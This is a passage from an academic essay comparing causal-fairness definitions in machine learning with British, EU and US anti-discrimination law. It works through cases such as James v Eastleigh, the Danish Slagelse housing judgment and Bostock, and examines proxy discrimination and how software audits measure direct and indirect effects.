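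Plečko and Bareinboim let the analyst forbid a spurious effect, but definitions that cover only causal paths starting at X cannot forbid one. Makhlouf and colleagues sort effects into fair, unfair and spurious, which implies that a spurious effect cannot be unfair. Excluding spurious effects from what counts as unfair fits indirect discrimination poorly, because the EU definition, quoted in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015), does not require ethnic origin to have caused the feature that a rule uses.

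The law does require a link between the rule and the disadvantage, as in *Essop*. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim cite the US Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision for a similar requirement. The region rule meets this requirement because the gap would shrink by 4 points if the employer dropped the rule.

The table shows how many of the 19 points each approach would count as objectionable if the employer could justify using experience but not region. Region is a confounder if members of group B live outside the capital because their grandparents settled there, and a mediator if they live there because landlords in the capital turn them away. The shortlisting rates are the same in both cases, and region has no effect on experience.

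| Approach | Region as confounder | Region as mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 15 | 19 |
| Resolving variables (experience is resolving) | 5 | 9 |
| Redlining paths (region is redlining) | 5 | 9 |
| Business-necessity set (experience only, with no limit on its size) | 9 | 9 |
| Direct and indirect discrimination law | 9 | 9 |

Only the business-necessity set gives the legal answer in both columns. In the mediator column, region and experience are both mediators, but the analyst still has to judge them separately. Regoli and colleagues note that a later version of Plečko and Bareinboim's framework allows this.

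As a partial answer, Kusner and colleagues recommend that the analyst usually treat a protected characteristic's causes, such as the mother's race, as protected too. In the hiring example, the family history that shaped both ethnic group and region would become protected. Region would then be an effect of a protected characteristic, so counterfactual fairness would forbid all 19 points in both columns. Zhang and colleagues cannot make this change because they assume that a protected characteristic has no causes in the graph.

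### Degrees of justification

A path is either permitted or not, whereas proportionality is a matter of degree. Suppose that 70% of group A and 55% of group B have at least three years' experience. If the employer required three years instead of five and gave the requirement the same weight, the experience gap would fall from 25 percentage points to 15, and its contribution to the shortlisting gap would fall from 10 points to 6. A tribunal might accept the three-year rule and reject the five-year one. But both rules use the same path from ethnic group through experience to the decision, so permitting or forbidding that path would allow both rules or neither.

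Modellers have several ways to limit the size of an effect along a path, rather than only permitting or forbidding the path. Nabi and Shpitser's bounds let an analyst tolerate a small effect along a forbidden path, though someone still has to decide how small. An analyst can also require a permitted effect to match the effect on the true outcome, which would catch an employer that gives experience more weight than the job warrants.

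Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, distinguish "weak" from "strong" business necessity, which gives each path three possible labels instead of two. Under weak necessity, the employer may reproduce the original disparity along a path, and under strong necessity it may also keep any disparity added by applying a cut-off to predictions. The added disparity can be large. In their example, managers used to hire 51% of male applicants and 49% of female ones. Software that learns these rates and accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least half will accept every man and no woman, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. The example uses sex directly to keep it simple, but a cut-off can also enlarge an indirect effect.

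*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) comes closest to a legal balancing exercise. It calculates how much a model's error rises when a developer closes a path, and how far the gap between the groups falls for each unit of added error. If the two groups are the same size and the software's formula also gives each applicant's true chance of doing the job well, dropping region would raise the average squared error by 0.010 and cut the gap by 4 points. Dropping experience would raise the error by 0.039 and cut the gap by 10 points, or about 2.6 points for each 0.010. The region rule therefore adds less accuracy for each point of disparity, which is useful evidence against it.

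Such figures still leave out part of the legal test. Accuracy matters only if the employer has a legitimate reason to care about what it is predicting, and no ratio determines how much disparity a gain in accuracy justifies. A court may also consider alternatives that are missing from the graph, such as asking applicants whether they are willing to move. An analyst who only permits or blocks paths in the existing software would not evaluate those alternatives.

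### Who chooses the permitted paths

Modellers reply that they never meant to calculate which paths are lawful. Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and legal requirements to determine the business-necessity set, and they call their own choice in the COMPAS example arbitrary. Nabi and Shpitser say the choice depends on the domain, and Makhlouf and colleagues leave it to an expert. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) bases it on ethical standards and context. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus and colleagues restate their proposal and describe the labelling of variables as "deliberate judgment calls".

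Causal models can help a court even though they cannot show whether a rule is justified. Comparisons of pass rates cannot show that either, and courts still use them as evidence. Once a court has decided that using experience is justified and using region is not, a model can estimate how much of the gap the employer must remove.

The reply is weaker if the legal decision depends on the model's results. A tribunal cannot judge whether a five-year rule is proportionate without knowing how much disparity it causes and how much it helps to predict performance. An analyst should therefore report the size of every effect before anyone labels the paths, because an analyst who reports only the total for the forbidden paths has already decided which paths the law forbids.

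Developers and auditors usually have to choose which paths to permit without a ruling. Yu and colleagues, for example, made their own decision to permit the education and experience on CVs but not the addresses. A British employer would have to prove that its particular job needed that education and experience. It might also be able to justify using addresses if the job involved emergency call-outs at night.

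## The lawyers' objection: direct discrimination can run through a proxy

Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct effect of X on Y. That effect is zero if the software doesn't use X, so on their account an employer that deletes ethnic group from the inputs faces at most a disparate impact claim. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), the lawyers Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and the computer scientist Reuben Binns argue that British and EU law is stricter, and that some widely used algorithms discriminate directly through a proxy without receiving the characteristic itself.

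Whether discrimination is direct or indirect matters because an employer can try to justify indirect discrimination by showing that its software predicts well, while accuracy is almost never a defence to direct discrimination. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects the accuracy defence to succeed often in indirect cases, since employers can say that no human method works as well. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, thinks courts should be more sceptical, because the software may be accurate only at predicting whom biased managers promoted.

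The objection has less force in the United States, where disparate treatment requires intent. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that most scholars have assumed that deleting the protected characteristic is enough to avoid disparate treatment unless someone chose the other inputs to harm a group.

### Inherent and subjective discrimination

European courts have found direct discrimination in two kinds of case even when the decision did not explicitly classify people by a protected characteristic. A decision is inherently discriminatory if its criterion is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, whatever the decision-maker was thinking. It is subjectively discriminatory if the characteristic influenced the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. For example, a manager discriminates subjectively if he rejects an applicant from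 ethnic group B for a spelling mistake he would have overlooked in an applicant from group A, even though spelling has no particular link to ethnicity.

Subjective discrimination is hard to apply to software. In the earlier example of biased ratings, managers gave good ratings to only 40 of the 60 good workers in group B. Kelly-Lyth notes that under British law, a worker harmed by a manager's implicit bias can claim direct discrimination. But an applicant later rejected by software trained on those ratings never met the managers, and the developer who trained it may not have thought about group B at all. Weerts and colleagues found no test in the case law that could be applied to a machine, because judges have decided such cases intuitively on their facts. Their paper therefore concentrates on inherent discrimination.

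### A swimming pool in Eastleigh

The leading British case on inherent discrimination is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so she swam free and he paid 75p. The causal graph is a chain:

$$X \text{ (sex)} \rightarrow W \text{ (pension status)} \rightarrow Y \text{ (free entry)}$$

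If X is 1 for women and 0 for men, and Z is age, the equations are

$$W = 1 \text{ if } Z \geq 65 - 5X, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$$Y = W$$

Sex does not appear in the equation for Y. If an analyst changes a visitor's sex and holds pension status fixed, the fee stays the same, so the direct effect is zero. Sex affects the fee only through pension status, and only for people aged 60 to 64. If 10% of male visitors are in that age range, giving men the same pension age as women would raise the share of men who swim free by 10 percentage points, and that whole increase is an indirect effect. On this reading, James had at most an indirect claim, which the council could answer by justifying its help for people who had stopped earning.

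The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found by three votes to two that the council had directly discriminated, although it had only meant to help people on low incomes. Lord Bridge reasoned that "pensionable age" was shorthand for 60 in women and 65 in men. A sign at the pool stating those two ages would plainly have discriminated by sex, and using the shorthand instead made no difference.

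### Pregnancy, religious signs and country of birth

In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre rejected the candidate its selection committee considered most suitable, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. Sex affected the decision only through pregnancy, so here too its direct effect is zero.

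The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *General Electric v Gilbert* (1976), a case about a benefits plan that excluded pregnancy. The Court reasoned that the plan divided people into pregnant women and everyone else, and that the second group included women as well as men. Congress overturned the decision by statute two years later.

In *WABE* (2021), the CJEU considered two German employers' rules. A nursery operator banned all visible signs of belief, and a chain of chemists banned only large and conspicuous ones. The court held that a ban on every visible sign is not direct discrimination if the employer applies it to all staff alike. A ban on only large signs may be direct discrimination, because the size of a sign can be inextricably linked to a particular religion, as with a headscarf, which cannot be as small as a cross on a necklace.

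*Jyske Finans* (2017) concerned a Danish lender that asked for extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. A Danish citizen born in Bosnia complained of ethnic discrimination. Math (2026) explains in *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* that the CJEU refused to presume that each country has only one ethnic group, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

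| Case | Feature used | Link to the characteristic | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *James* | pension status | sex settles it for anyone aged 60 to 64 | direct |
| *Dekker* | pregnancy | only women can be pregnant, but most are not | direct |
| *WABE* | large religious signs | some religions call for them | direct if the link is inextricable |
| *Jyske Finans* | country of birth | one country can contain many ethnic groups | neither |

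If the analyst draws the feature as a separate variable, the direct effect is zero in every row, so it cannot explain why the rulings differ.

### How close the link must be

British courts look for an exact correspondence between the feature and the characteristic. In *James*, every woman aged 60 to 64 qualified for free swimming and no man of that age did. In *Patmalniece* (2011), a Latvian pensioner challenged a rule that reserved a benefit for people with a right to reside in the United Kingdom. Every British citizen had that right, but only some foreigners did. Because some foreigners could satisfy the rule, the Supreme Court treated it as indirect discrimination by nationality, which it found justified.

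This makes direct discrimination easy to recognise but also easy to avoid. If everyone in group A lives in the capital but only 1% of group B does, a rule based on region would sort applicants almost, but not exactly, as an explicit ethnic bar would.

The CJEU's phrase "inextricably linked" is looser than the British test, and the court has not defined it precisely. Under *WABE*, a rule can be inextricably linked to several religions at once. CJEU decisions made since the end of 2020 do not bind British courts, though the courts may take account of them, so the two tests may diverge further.

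### The Danish housing judgment

The CJEU's fullest recent treatment of the subject is *Slagelse*, a judgment of 18 December 2025 on Danish public housing. Danish law classes a housing area as vulnerable if it meets at least two of four criteria: low employment, many criminal convictions, little education and low incomes. A vulnerable area is a "parallel society" if more than half of its residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", and after five years it becomes a "transformation area". Until 2021 the statute called parallel societies "ghettos" and transformation areas "hard ghettos".

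In a transformation area, the housing association and the council must plan to reduce public family housing to 40% of all homes by 2030. They may sell buildings, demolish them or convert them into housing for young people, which can mean ending tenants' leases. This duty does not apply in vulnerable areas that do not pass the 50% mark.

"Western" countries are the EU members, Britain, a few other European states, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. People from anywhere else are classed as non-Western, a category that covers 88% of the world's population. It also includes some Danish citizens born in Denmark, depending on their parents' birthplace and nationality.

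The disputes concerned Ringparken, an estate in Slagelse where 55.6% of residents were in the non-Western category, and Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen, where about 80% were. At Ringparken, the landlord ended 17 leases, choosing the tenants by income and recent convictions, without regard to origin. The Danish government argued that its category depended only on country of birth and citizenship, like the lender's rule in *Jyske Finans*, and that people from most of the world share no common ethnicity.

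The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, disagreed. Ćapeta (2025), in *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta delivered on 13 February 2025*, wrote that a law can divide people by ethnic origin into "us" and "them" even if "they" are a mixed group. She considered the discrimination direct because tenants in vulnerable areas lived in similar social conditions but did not risk losing their leases, and the only difference was the share of non-Western residents in their areas. In her view, it did not matter that the landlord had chosen individual tenants by other criteria, or that the legislature meant to help immigrants integrate.

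Ćapeta relied heavily on *CHEZ* (2015). In that case, a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters more than six metres up in a mostly Roma district, but below two metres elsewhere. The complainant was not Roma, but the CJEU held that she could still rely on the directive. It also held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents.

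In *Slagelse*, the CJEU (2025) ruled that the Danish law is direct discrimination on two conditions. The legislature must have based it on the ethnic origin of most residents, and the law must treat everyone in those areas less favourably than people in comparable areas below the 50% mark. The court made several points that favour the tenants:

- Nationality or country of birth is not enough on its own to establish ethnic origin, but the Danish category combines several such factors.
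- A category can be linked to ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups.
- A higher risk of losing a lease is already less favourable treatment, and tenants outside the non-Western category can complain of it too.
- The documents behind a law can show what it was based on. The full judgment, published in Danish as the CJEU's *Domstolens dom* (2025), quotes a government plan from 2018 that begins with Denmark's changed "ethnic composition" and blames parallel societies on people of non-Western background.

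The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so it left the High Court of Eastern Denmark to determine whether the two conditions were met and whether the term "transformation area" was stigmatising. According to Math, once the burden of proof shifts, the government must prove that the law was in no way based on residents' ethnic origin.

If the Danish court found no direct discrimination, it had to consider whether the law discriminated indirectly and, if so, whether the government could justify it. The CJEU's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), singles out a weakness in the government's case. A law meant to promote social cohesion should do so consistently. This one imposes no plans on areas that have similar social problems but fewer non-Western residents.

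In a causal model of the case, the direct effect depends on whether X describes the tenant or the estate. If X is a tenant's own ethnic origin, changing it while she stays at the same address leaves her lease equally at risk, unless the estate is exactly at the threshold, so the direct effect is practically zero. If X is instead whether an estate has a non-Western majority, two estates with the same employment, crime, education and income but different values of X have different duties, and the whole difference is a direct effect. The CJEU's comparison with vulnerable areas is of this second kind. A modeller can reproduce it, but would first have to know to compare estates rather than tenants.

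Critics of the judgment disagree about how neutral the Danish criterion was. Atrey (2026), in *Addressing Xenophobia in EU Law*, welcomes the outcome but considers "non-Western" neutral on its face and less closely linked to ethnic origin than the district in *CHEZ*. She argues that the CJEU collapsed the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination by treating the criterion as direct discrimination. De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, think the scheme was so plainly direct discrimination that the passage on indirect discrimination may confuse national courts. They still find its guidance useful, because Denmark could later drop the words "non-Western" and target the same neighbourhoods through social and economic criteria. They also object to the rule that a single factor is never enough to establish ethnic origin, because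 a surname or skin colour alone can mark someone out as foreign, and a government could exploit the rule by choosing one such factor.

These disagreements also affect causal models, because a modeller has to decide whether "non-Western" is X itself or a proxy for it. Atrey's argument supports treating it as a proxy, but the preparatory documents make it hard to argue that the legislature meant anything other than ethnic origin.

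Denmark's Supreme Court has since ruled against seven tenant households in a related case. CBS News' *Top Denmark court upholds law allowing eviction of "non-Western" residents from "ghettos"* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the court held that evictions from an estate in Helsingør in 2022 were not ethnic discrimination. According to MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026), rebuilding had reduced the estate's population below the law's minimum of 1,000, and a report by the housing company described how the estate was to avoid a stricter classification. The estate was therefore in a different position from those in *Slagelse*, but the ruling shows that tenants cannot count on Danish courts to find discrimination.

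### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Legislatures leave documents that explain their choices, but with a trained model there are usually only inputs, parameters and outputs to examine. Weerts and colleagues therefore propose a test for inherent discrimination that does not depend on anyone's reasons. To meet this test, a model must contain a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic ("proxy capacity") and apply it in a way that leaves someone worse off ("proxy use").

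Both parts are necessary. A photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, so almost any facial recognition system can sort people by race. That does not mean every such system uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

A feature's capacity to serve as a proxy can be statistical or causal. Statistical capacity requires only an association with the protected characteristic, so region has it in the hiring example. Kilbertus and colleagues count a feature as a proxy only if the characteristic affects it, which excludes region as long as region is a confounder. British and EU courts have not required this causal effect. If everyone in group A lived in the capital and everyone in group B lived elsewhere, region would correspond exactly to group membership, however the association had arisen.

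"Use" also has more than one meaning. Suppose software for hiring programmers gives a lot of weight to experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the degree subject on an application hardly changes the score. But someone who had studied computer science would probably have started programming earlier, so intervening on degree subject and updating experience to match could change the score considerably. Kilbertus and colleagues would count the larger change. The smaller one seems closer to the legal question of which criterion the employer applied.

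Weerts and colleagues tried a statistical measure of capacity on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The measure, mutual information, is the average amount that one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;W) = \sum_{x,w} P(x,w) \ln \frac{P(x,w)}{P(x)P(w)}$$

The mutual information between two variables is zero if they are unrelated. About a third of the people in the dataset are women, so a feature that revealed everyone's sex would score about 0.63. The "relationship" feature scored 0.271, about 43% of the maximum. This is an average, and the feature's values differ widely in how much they reveal. "Husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex almost perfectly, while "not in family" reveals very little.

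The same feature can also be capable of serving as a proxy for sex without the model using it as one. A model that gives equal credit to husbands and wives rewards marriage, while one that gives credit only to husbands rewards married men. An auditor who looked only at the score of 0.271 could not tell the two models apart.

Mutual information is also a poor guide to the legal category in other ways. Suppose that half of all applicants are women and that 3% of the women are pregnant. The mutual information between sex and pregnancy is only about 0.011, because most women are not pregnant and knowing that an applicant is not pregnant reveals almost nothing about their sex. In the hiring example, if the two groups are the same size, the mutual information between ethnic group and region is about 0.020. The figure for region is nearly twice the figure for pregnancy, although rejecting pregnant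 applicants is a textbook case of direct discrimination and the region rule is at most a doubtful one.

For a one-sided link such as pregnancy, an auditor would do better to check each value of a feature separately. Everyone with the value "pregnant" is a woman, while 40% of the applicants from the capital are in group B. Weerts and colleagues present their framework as a way to find warning signs. A model that passes may still discriminate directly, and some proxy discrimination is not direct discrimination in law.

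### Why the proxy predicts

The American law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more narrowly. As Weerts and colleagues explain, Prince and Schwarcz use the term only for cases in which a feature predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic does. They treat it as a form of disparate impact.

One example is an insurer that charges more to members of a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts medical costs only because the mutation that causes the disease leads people to join. If the insurer knew who had the mutation, knowing who was a member would not improve its predictions. Another example is a car insurer that uses part-time work to predict claims because women work part-time more often and tend to drive more safely.

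Prince and Schwarcz would not call it proxy discrimination if an employer's software preferred applicants with a large vocabulary. In this example, education makes people less religious, as in Zhang and Bareinboim's imaginary society, and also enlarges their vocabulary. The software therefore disadvantages believers, but vocabulary predicts performance because of education, and would do so even if religion were unrelated to education.

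This distinction helps identify software that has reconstructed a characteristic its developer deleted, but it does not match what counts as direct discrimination in Europe. Many men work part-time, so a British court would probably treat the car insurer's rule as indirect discrimination. In *James*, the council used pension status as a sign of low income. Pensioners of either sex have less money mainly because they have stopped working, so this would not be proxy discrimination under the narrower definition, yet the House of Lords found direct discrimination.

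### Proxies made of several features

Software can also combine features that are harmless separately into a proxy. Suppose a city has a northern and a southern half, and every applicant went to either a state school or a church school. Members of group A either come from the north and went to state schools, or come from the south and went to church schools. Members of group B have the other two combinations, and all four combinations are equally common.

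Each half of the city and each type of school is then evenly split between the groups, so the mutual information between ethnic group and either feature alone is zero. Together, the two features identify everyone's group. Software that shortlists only people with the combinations "north, state" and "south, church" therefore has the same effect as an explicit ethnic bar, but an auditor who checks one feature at a time would not detect this.

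*Slagelse* gives some support to treating a combination as a single criterion. Country of birth alone was not enough in *Jyske Finans*, but the category in *Slagelse* combined a person's birthplace with the nationality and birthplace of their parents, and the CJEU was willing to regard the result as ethnic. The Danish legislature had defined and named that combination, whereas a machine learning model may combine hundreds of features, and nobody may know which combinations it relies on.

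An auditor can train a second model to predict ethnic group from all the inputs, but this tests only whether the inputs could serve as a proxy, and with enough data the prediction will often be good. To detect whether the program also uses a proxy, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, proposed searching inside it for intermediate results that are both strongly associated with the characteristic and influential on the output. The search requires access to the program, and the auditor still has to choose how strong the association must be. The association is perfect in the city example, but actual software is more likely to contain a quantity that identifies, say, 90% of group B. Such a quantity would fail the British test of exact correspondence, and the EU case law does not settle whether its link to the characteristic is inextricable.

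### Making the proxy part of X

Modellers have a possible reply to *James*. If the characteristic completely determines a mediator, once other facts such as age are given, they can treat the mediator as part of X. Substituting the equation for pension status into the equation for the fee gives

$$Y = 1 \text{ if } Z \geq 65 - 5X, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Sex is now an input to the decision, and the direct effect for a man of 61 is the difference between paying and swimming free. This change is justified because whether an effect is direct always depends on which variables the modeller includes. The bonus in the hiring example would become an indirect effect if the graph had a separate variable for the ethnicity box on the application form. Modellers leave that variable out because everybody regards the box as standing for ethnic group.

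*Dekker* is harder, because sex does not determine pregnancy. A modeller could extend the rule to any feature that only members of the protected group can have, and treat a decision against people with that feature as a direct effect. This works for pregnancy and for a degree from a women's college. But in a small dataset, everyone from a particular street may belong to group B by chance. The data would look the same as in the pregnancy case, so the modeller needs a reason beyond the frequencies to think the link is more than a coincidence.

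The repair fails for *WABE* and *Slagelse*. Religion does not determine whether someone wears a large sign, and people of many religions may wear one. Ethnic origin does not determine whether Danish law classes someone as non-Western, since birthplace and citizenship matter too. Once a court had found the link close enough, a modeller could merge these features with X to make the graph agree with the judgment. But a developer choosing inputs for new software needs to predict what a court would find, and merging the features afterwards does not help with that.

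## Whether "because of" means the same as a causal effect

A claimant who can prove which criterion the software applied must still connect her rejection to her protected characteristic. Title VII and the Equality Act both use "because of" for this connection. Causal modellers take the phrase to describe a direct effect, and some American judgments support this reading. British judges more often look for the employer's reason, which can lead to a different answer on the same facts.

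### But-for causation

In *Carson v Bethlehem Steel* (1996), the case Pearl cited, a white supervisor dismissed Cathy Carson, who is also white, before the end of her probation, and the company gave her job to another white worker. The company said she could not get along with her colleagues. Carson replied that a Black colleague was more to blame and should have been dismissed instead. The judges held that the race of her replacement did not settle whether the dismissal was discriminatory (FindLaw, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*). They used the test that Pearl quoted, in which only the employee's race changes and "everything else" stays the same.

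The judges gave the example of an employer that ranks its staff every year and keeps white workers who rank in the top half, but Black workers only if they rank in the top quarter. A Black worker at the 60th percentile loses his job, while white workers at the same level keep theirs. This is race discrimination, even if the employer later hires another Black worker. A modeller would treat the ranking as a mediator, hold it at the 60th percentile and change only race, which gives a direct effect for one person. Carson lost because she had too little evidence that race was the real reason. It was not the court's role to decide whether the company had blamed the right person. The same court has continued to use the formula in the 2020s, as a later judgment on FindLaw shows.

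The US Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) made a similar test central to Title VII. Three employers had dismissed workers for being gay or transgender, and the Court held by six votes to three that this was sex discrimination. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "because of" includes but-for causation, so a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal, each may be a but-for cause of the collision. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by naming a second factor, even a more important one. It also cannot escape liability by arguing that it treats men and women equally as groups, because Title VII protects each individual.

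The difficulty lies in changing only one thing. Let X be 1 for men and 0 for women, let W be 1 for people attracted to men and 0 for people attracted to women, and let Y be 1 if the employer dismisses the worker. An employer that dismisses gay people follows the rule

$$Y = 1 \text{ if } X = W, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

For a gay man, X and W are both 1. Gorsuch changed X to 0 and left W at 1, which makes the comparator a woman attracted to men. She keeps her job, so sex is a but-for cause. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, objects that this comparison changes sexual orientation as well as sex. Holding sexual orientation fixed instead makes the comparator a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have dismissed. Sex has a full direct effect in the first comparison and none in the second because the two apply the same but-for test while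 holding different things fixed.

Krishnamurthi and Mitchell Berman propose that, when changing one fact forces a change in another, the analyst should not change a fact known to have been among the employer's motives in order to hold fixed one that probably was not. Under that principle, orientation stays fixed and the gay claimants lose. Krishnamurthi, who supports the result in *Bostock*, concludes that but-for causation is the wrong foundation for it. The but-for test also fails to protect bisexual workers, since an employer that dismisses a bisexual man would usually have dismissed a bisexual woman as well. The Court answered the employers that nobody can apply a rule about homosexuality without applying a rule about sex, which is closer to the reasoning about inextricable proxies than to measuring an effect.

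### Reasons that contributed without deciding the outcome

The applicant from group B who scored 7.5 in the earlier example would still have missed the shortlist with the bonus for group A. Her ethnic group is therefore not a but-for cause of the rejection, although she would have scored one point higher in group A.

American law can still cover her case. In 1991 Congress added a provision to Title VII that lets a claimant win by showing that a protected trait was a "motivating factor" in the decision, and Gorsuch noted that an employer can be liable under it even if the trait was not a but-for cause. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court cannot award damages or order it to hire her, but the employer has still broken the law. In her case, a modeller would find no effect on shortlisting but would find the missing point by measuring the effect on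 the score.

British courts adopted a comparable rule in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999). Nagarajan had brought several race discrimination claims against London Regional Transport and associated companies, and later applied to London Regional Transport for a job and was rejected. An industrial tribunal found that his earlier claims had influenced the interviewers "consciously or subconsciously". The Court of Appeal required proof of a conscious motive, but the House of Lords did not. According to XpertHR's *Race discrimination*, it was enough that the earlier claims had a "significant influence on the outcome".

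Nagarajan's claim was for victimisation, which means punishing someone for using discrimination law, but the judges applied the same reasoning to direct discrimination. Lord Nicholls remarked that people do not always recognise their own prejudices (quoted in the case summary *Bias may not be intentional*). The "significant influence" standard is still used. *Tribunal wrong to focus on employer's motivation* (Meyer and Larter, 2026) describes a disabled civil servant's appeal in which a tribunal should have considered whether his disability had a significant influence on his treatment.

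In *Igen v Wong* (2005) the Court of Appeal took a "significant" influence to mean one that is more than trivial, so it need not be large. No court has expressed that threshold in percentage points. A modeller can estimate how much a characteristic influenced a score, but a tribunal has to decide whether the influence was trivial.

### A characteristic in the background

Something can also be a cause in the ordinary sense without being a reason. Thompsons' *B v A* describes the 2007 case of that name, in which a solicitor, B, had a consensual relationship with his assistant, A. On 6 February 2005 he saw her with a younger man from her university and dismissed her the same day. The employment tribunal found that he had acted out of jealousy. It also found that he would not have dismissed her but for her sex, and so held that he had directly discriminated against her.

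The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed. It said that B had dismissed her because their relationship had broken down, "nothing more and nothing less than that", and that the lower tribunal should have asked why he did it instead of applying a but-for test. Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions, warns that this reasoning could help harassers excuse their conduct, since harassment often follows a rejected advance.

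The two tribunals were in effect looking at different causal quantities. The first relied on the total effect. If A had been a man, and everything that depended on her sex had changed too, there would have been no affair, no jealousy and no dismissal. The appeal tribunal's conclusion matches a direct effect of zero. If only A's sex changes, and the relationship and its breakdown stay as they were, B still dismisses the employee. The words "everything else" in *Carson* make clear that the mediators stay fixed, which "but for" leaves open. On these facts, Pearl's direct effect gives the British answer better than a loose but-for test does.

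In *James v Eastleigh*, the direct effect was zero, but the majority in the House of Lords used a but-for test to find direct discrimination. In *Amnesty International v Ahmed* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal tried to reconcile *James* with other decisions. Amnesty had refused to appoint a Sudanese woman as its researcher on Sudan because she might not appear impartial. The tribunal held that the ultimate question is always the ground of the treatment, regardless of whether the employer discriminates on purpose or through a benign policy (Stride, 2009).

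Sometimes the criterion for a decision includes the protected characteristic. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Mr J Saldanha*, the tax authority had withdrawn an offer of a posting in Italy to an employee of Asian origin because it feared he would suffer discrimination there. His origin was an explicit part of the decision, so the tribunal did not need to examine anyone's mental processes, and race did not have to be the only reason. Pension status in *James* incorporated a sex-based age limit in the same way, but a failed love affair does not incorporate anyone's sex. A modeller has to settle this legal point before drawing the graph, and can then decide which mediators to hold fixed in each case.

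The comparator in *B v A* is a further problem because it changes B as well as A. The appeal tribunal thought the right comparison was with a gay male employer and a gay male employee, since a heterosexual man would not have had the affair with a male assistant. Other tribunals have chosen differently. In *Schofield v Stuart Kaufmann* (2002), a firm dismissed a woman after her former boyfriend, a lawyer there, told the owner he would leave unless it did. The tribunal compared her with a heterosexual man, and she won. Another appeal panel later said it would have preferred to compare her with a gay man.

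The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Ms J Vernon v Azure Support Services Ltd and Others* (2014) made the choice of comparator less important. A catering company at Port Vale Football Club forbade its staff to have relationships with the players. It dismissed its sales manager after rumours about her and a player, but nobody took any action against the player. The company argued that the tribunal should have compared her with a gay man who was involved with a footballer. The appeal tribunal thought that either he or a heterosexual man involved with a hypothetical female footballer would be close enough, and upheld the finding of sex discrimination. British law thus requires similar circumstances but allows more than one imagined comparison. A structural causal model gives a single answer, but only after somebody has specified the imagined situation exactly.

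Judges still distinguish the reason for a decision from its background. An agency and a theatre ended their contracts with the actress Seyi Omooba after a public outcry over old posts in which she had described homosexuality as sinful. Dukes (2026), in *Belief, context and causation*, takes the Court of Appeal's decision in her case against the agency as a reminder that a belief can be part of the background to a dismissal without causing it. In most causal graphs of these events, her belief would have an effect on the dismissal, since without it there would have been no posts and no outcry.

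### "Robust causality" in disparate impact

Disparate impact claims also need a causal link, but it runs from the defendant's policy to the disparity. In *Texas Department of Housing v Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas organisation complained that the state awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It also imposed a "robust causality" requirement, under which the claimant must point to a policy that causes the disparity, so that defendants are not liable for racial imbalances they did not create.

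The relevant intervention here is to change the policy, such as by dropping the region rule in the hiring example, while leaving everyone's race as it is. The Court did not say how strong the link must be to count as robust. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, note that some scholars regard it as a higher standard than ordinary causation, and contrast it with the more flexible approach of British courts.

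### From an average effect to one claimant

*Bostock* concerns what happened to an individual, whereas an audit usually measures an average. For example, a rejected applicant from group B has less than five years' experience and lives outside the capital, so X, W and Z are all 0. The software shortlists 10% of such applicants. It would shortlist 15% if it treated them as members of group A and left their experience and region unchanged. The direct effect is 5 percentage points, but this average does not show whether the bonus would have changed her own result.

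Of 100 applicants with her record, the software shortlists 10 and rejects 90. It would shortlist 15 if it treated them all as group A. If no applicant would lose a place through this change, as the earlier calculation for the whole of group B assumed, 5 of the 90 rejected applicants would gain one, and the probability that she is among them is 5/90, or 5.6%.

The change might also harm some people. The software could use a separate formula for each group, so that a phrase in a CV counts in favour of an applicant from group B and against one from group A. Let c be the number who would lose their places. The total still has to rise by 5, so 5 + c rejected applicants must gain places. Since only 10 people were on the list to begin with, c lies between 0 and 10:

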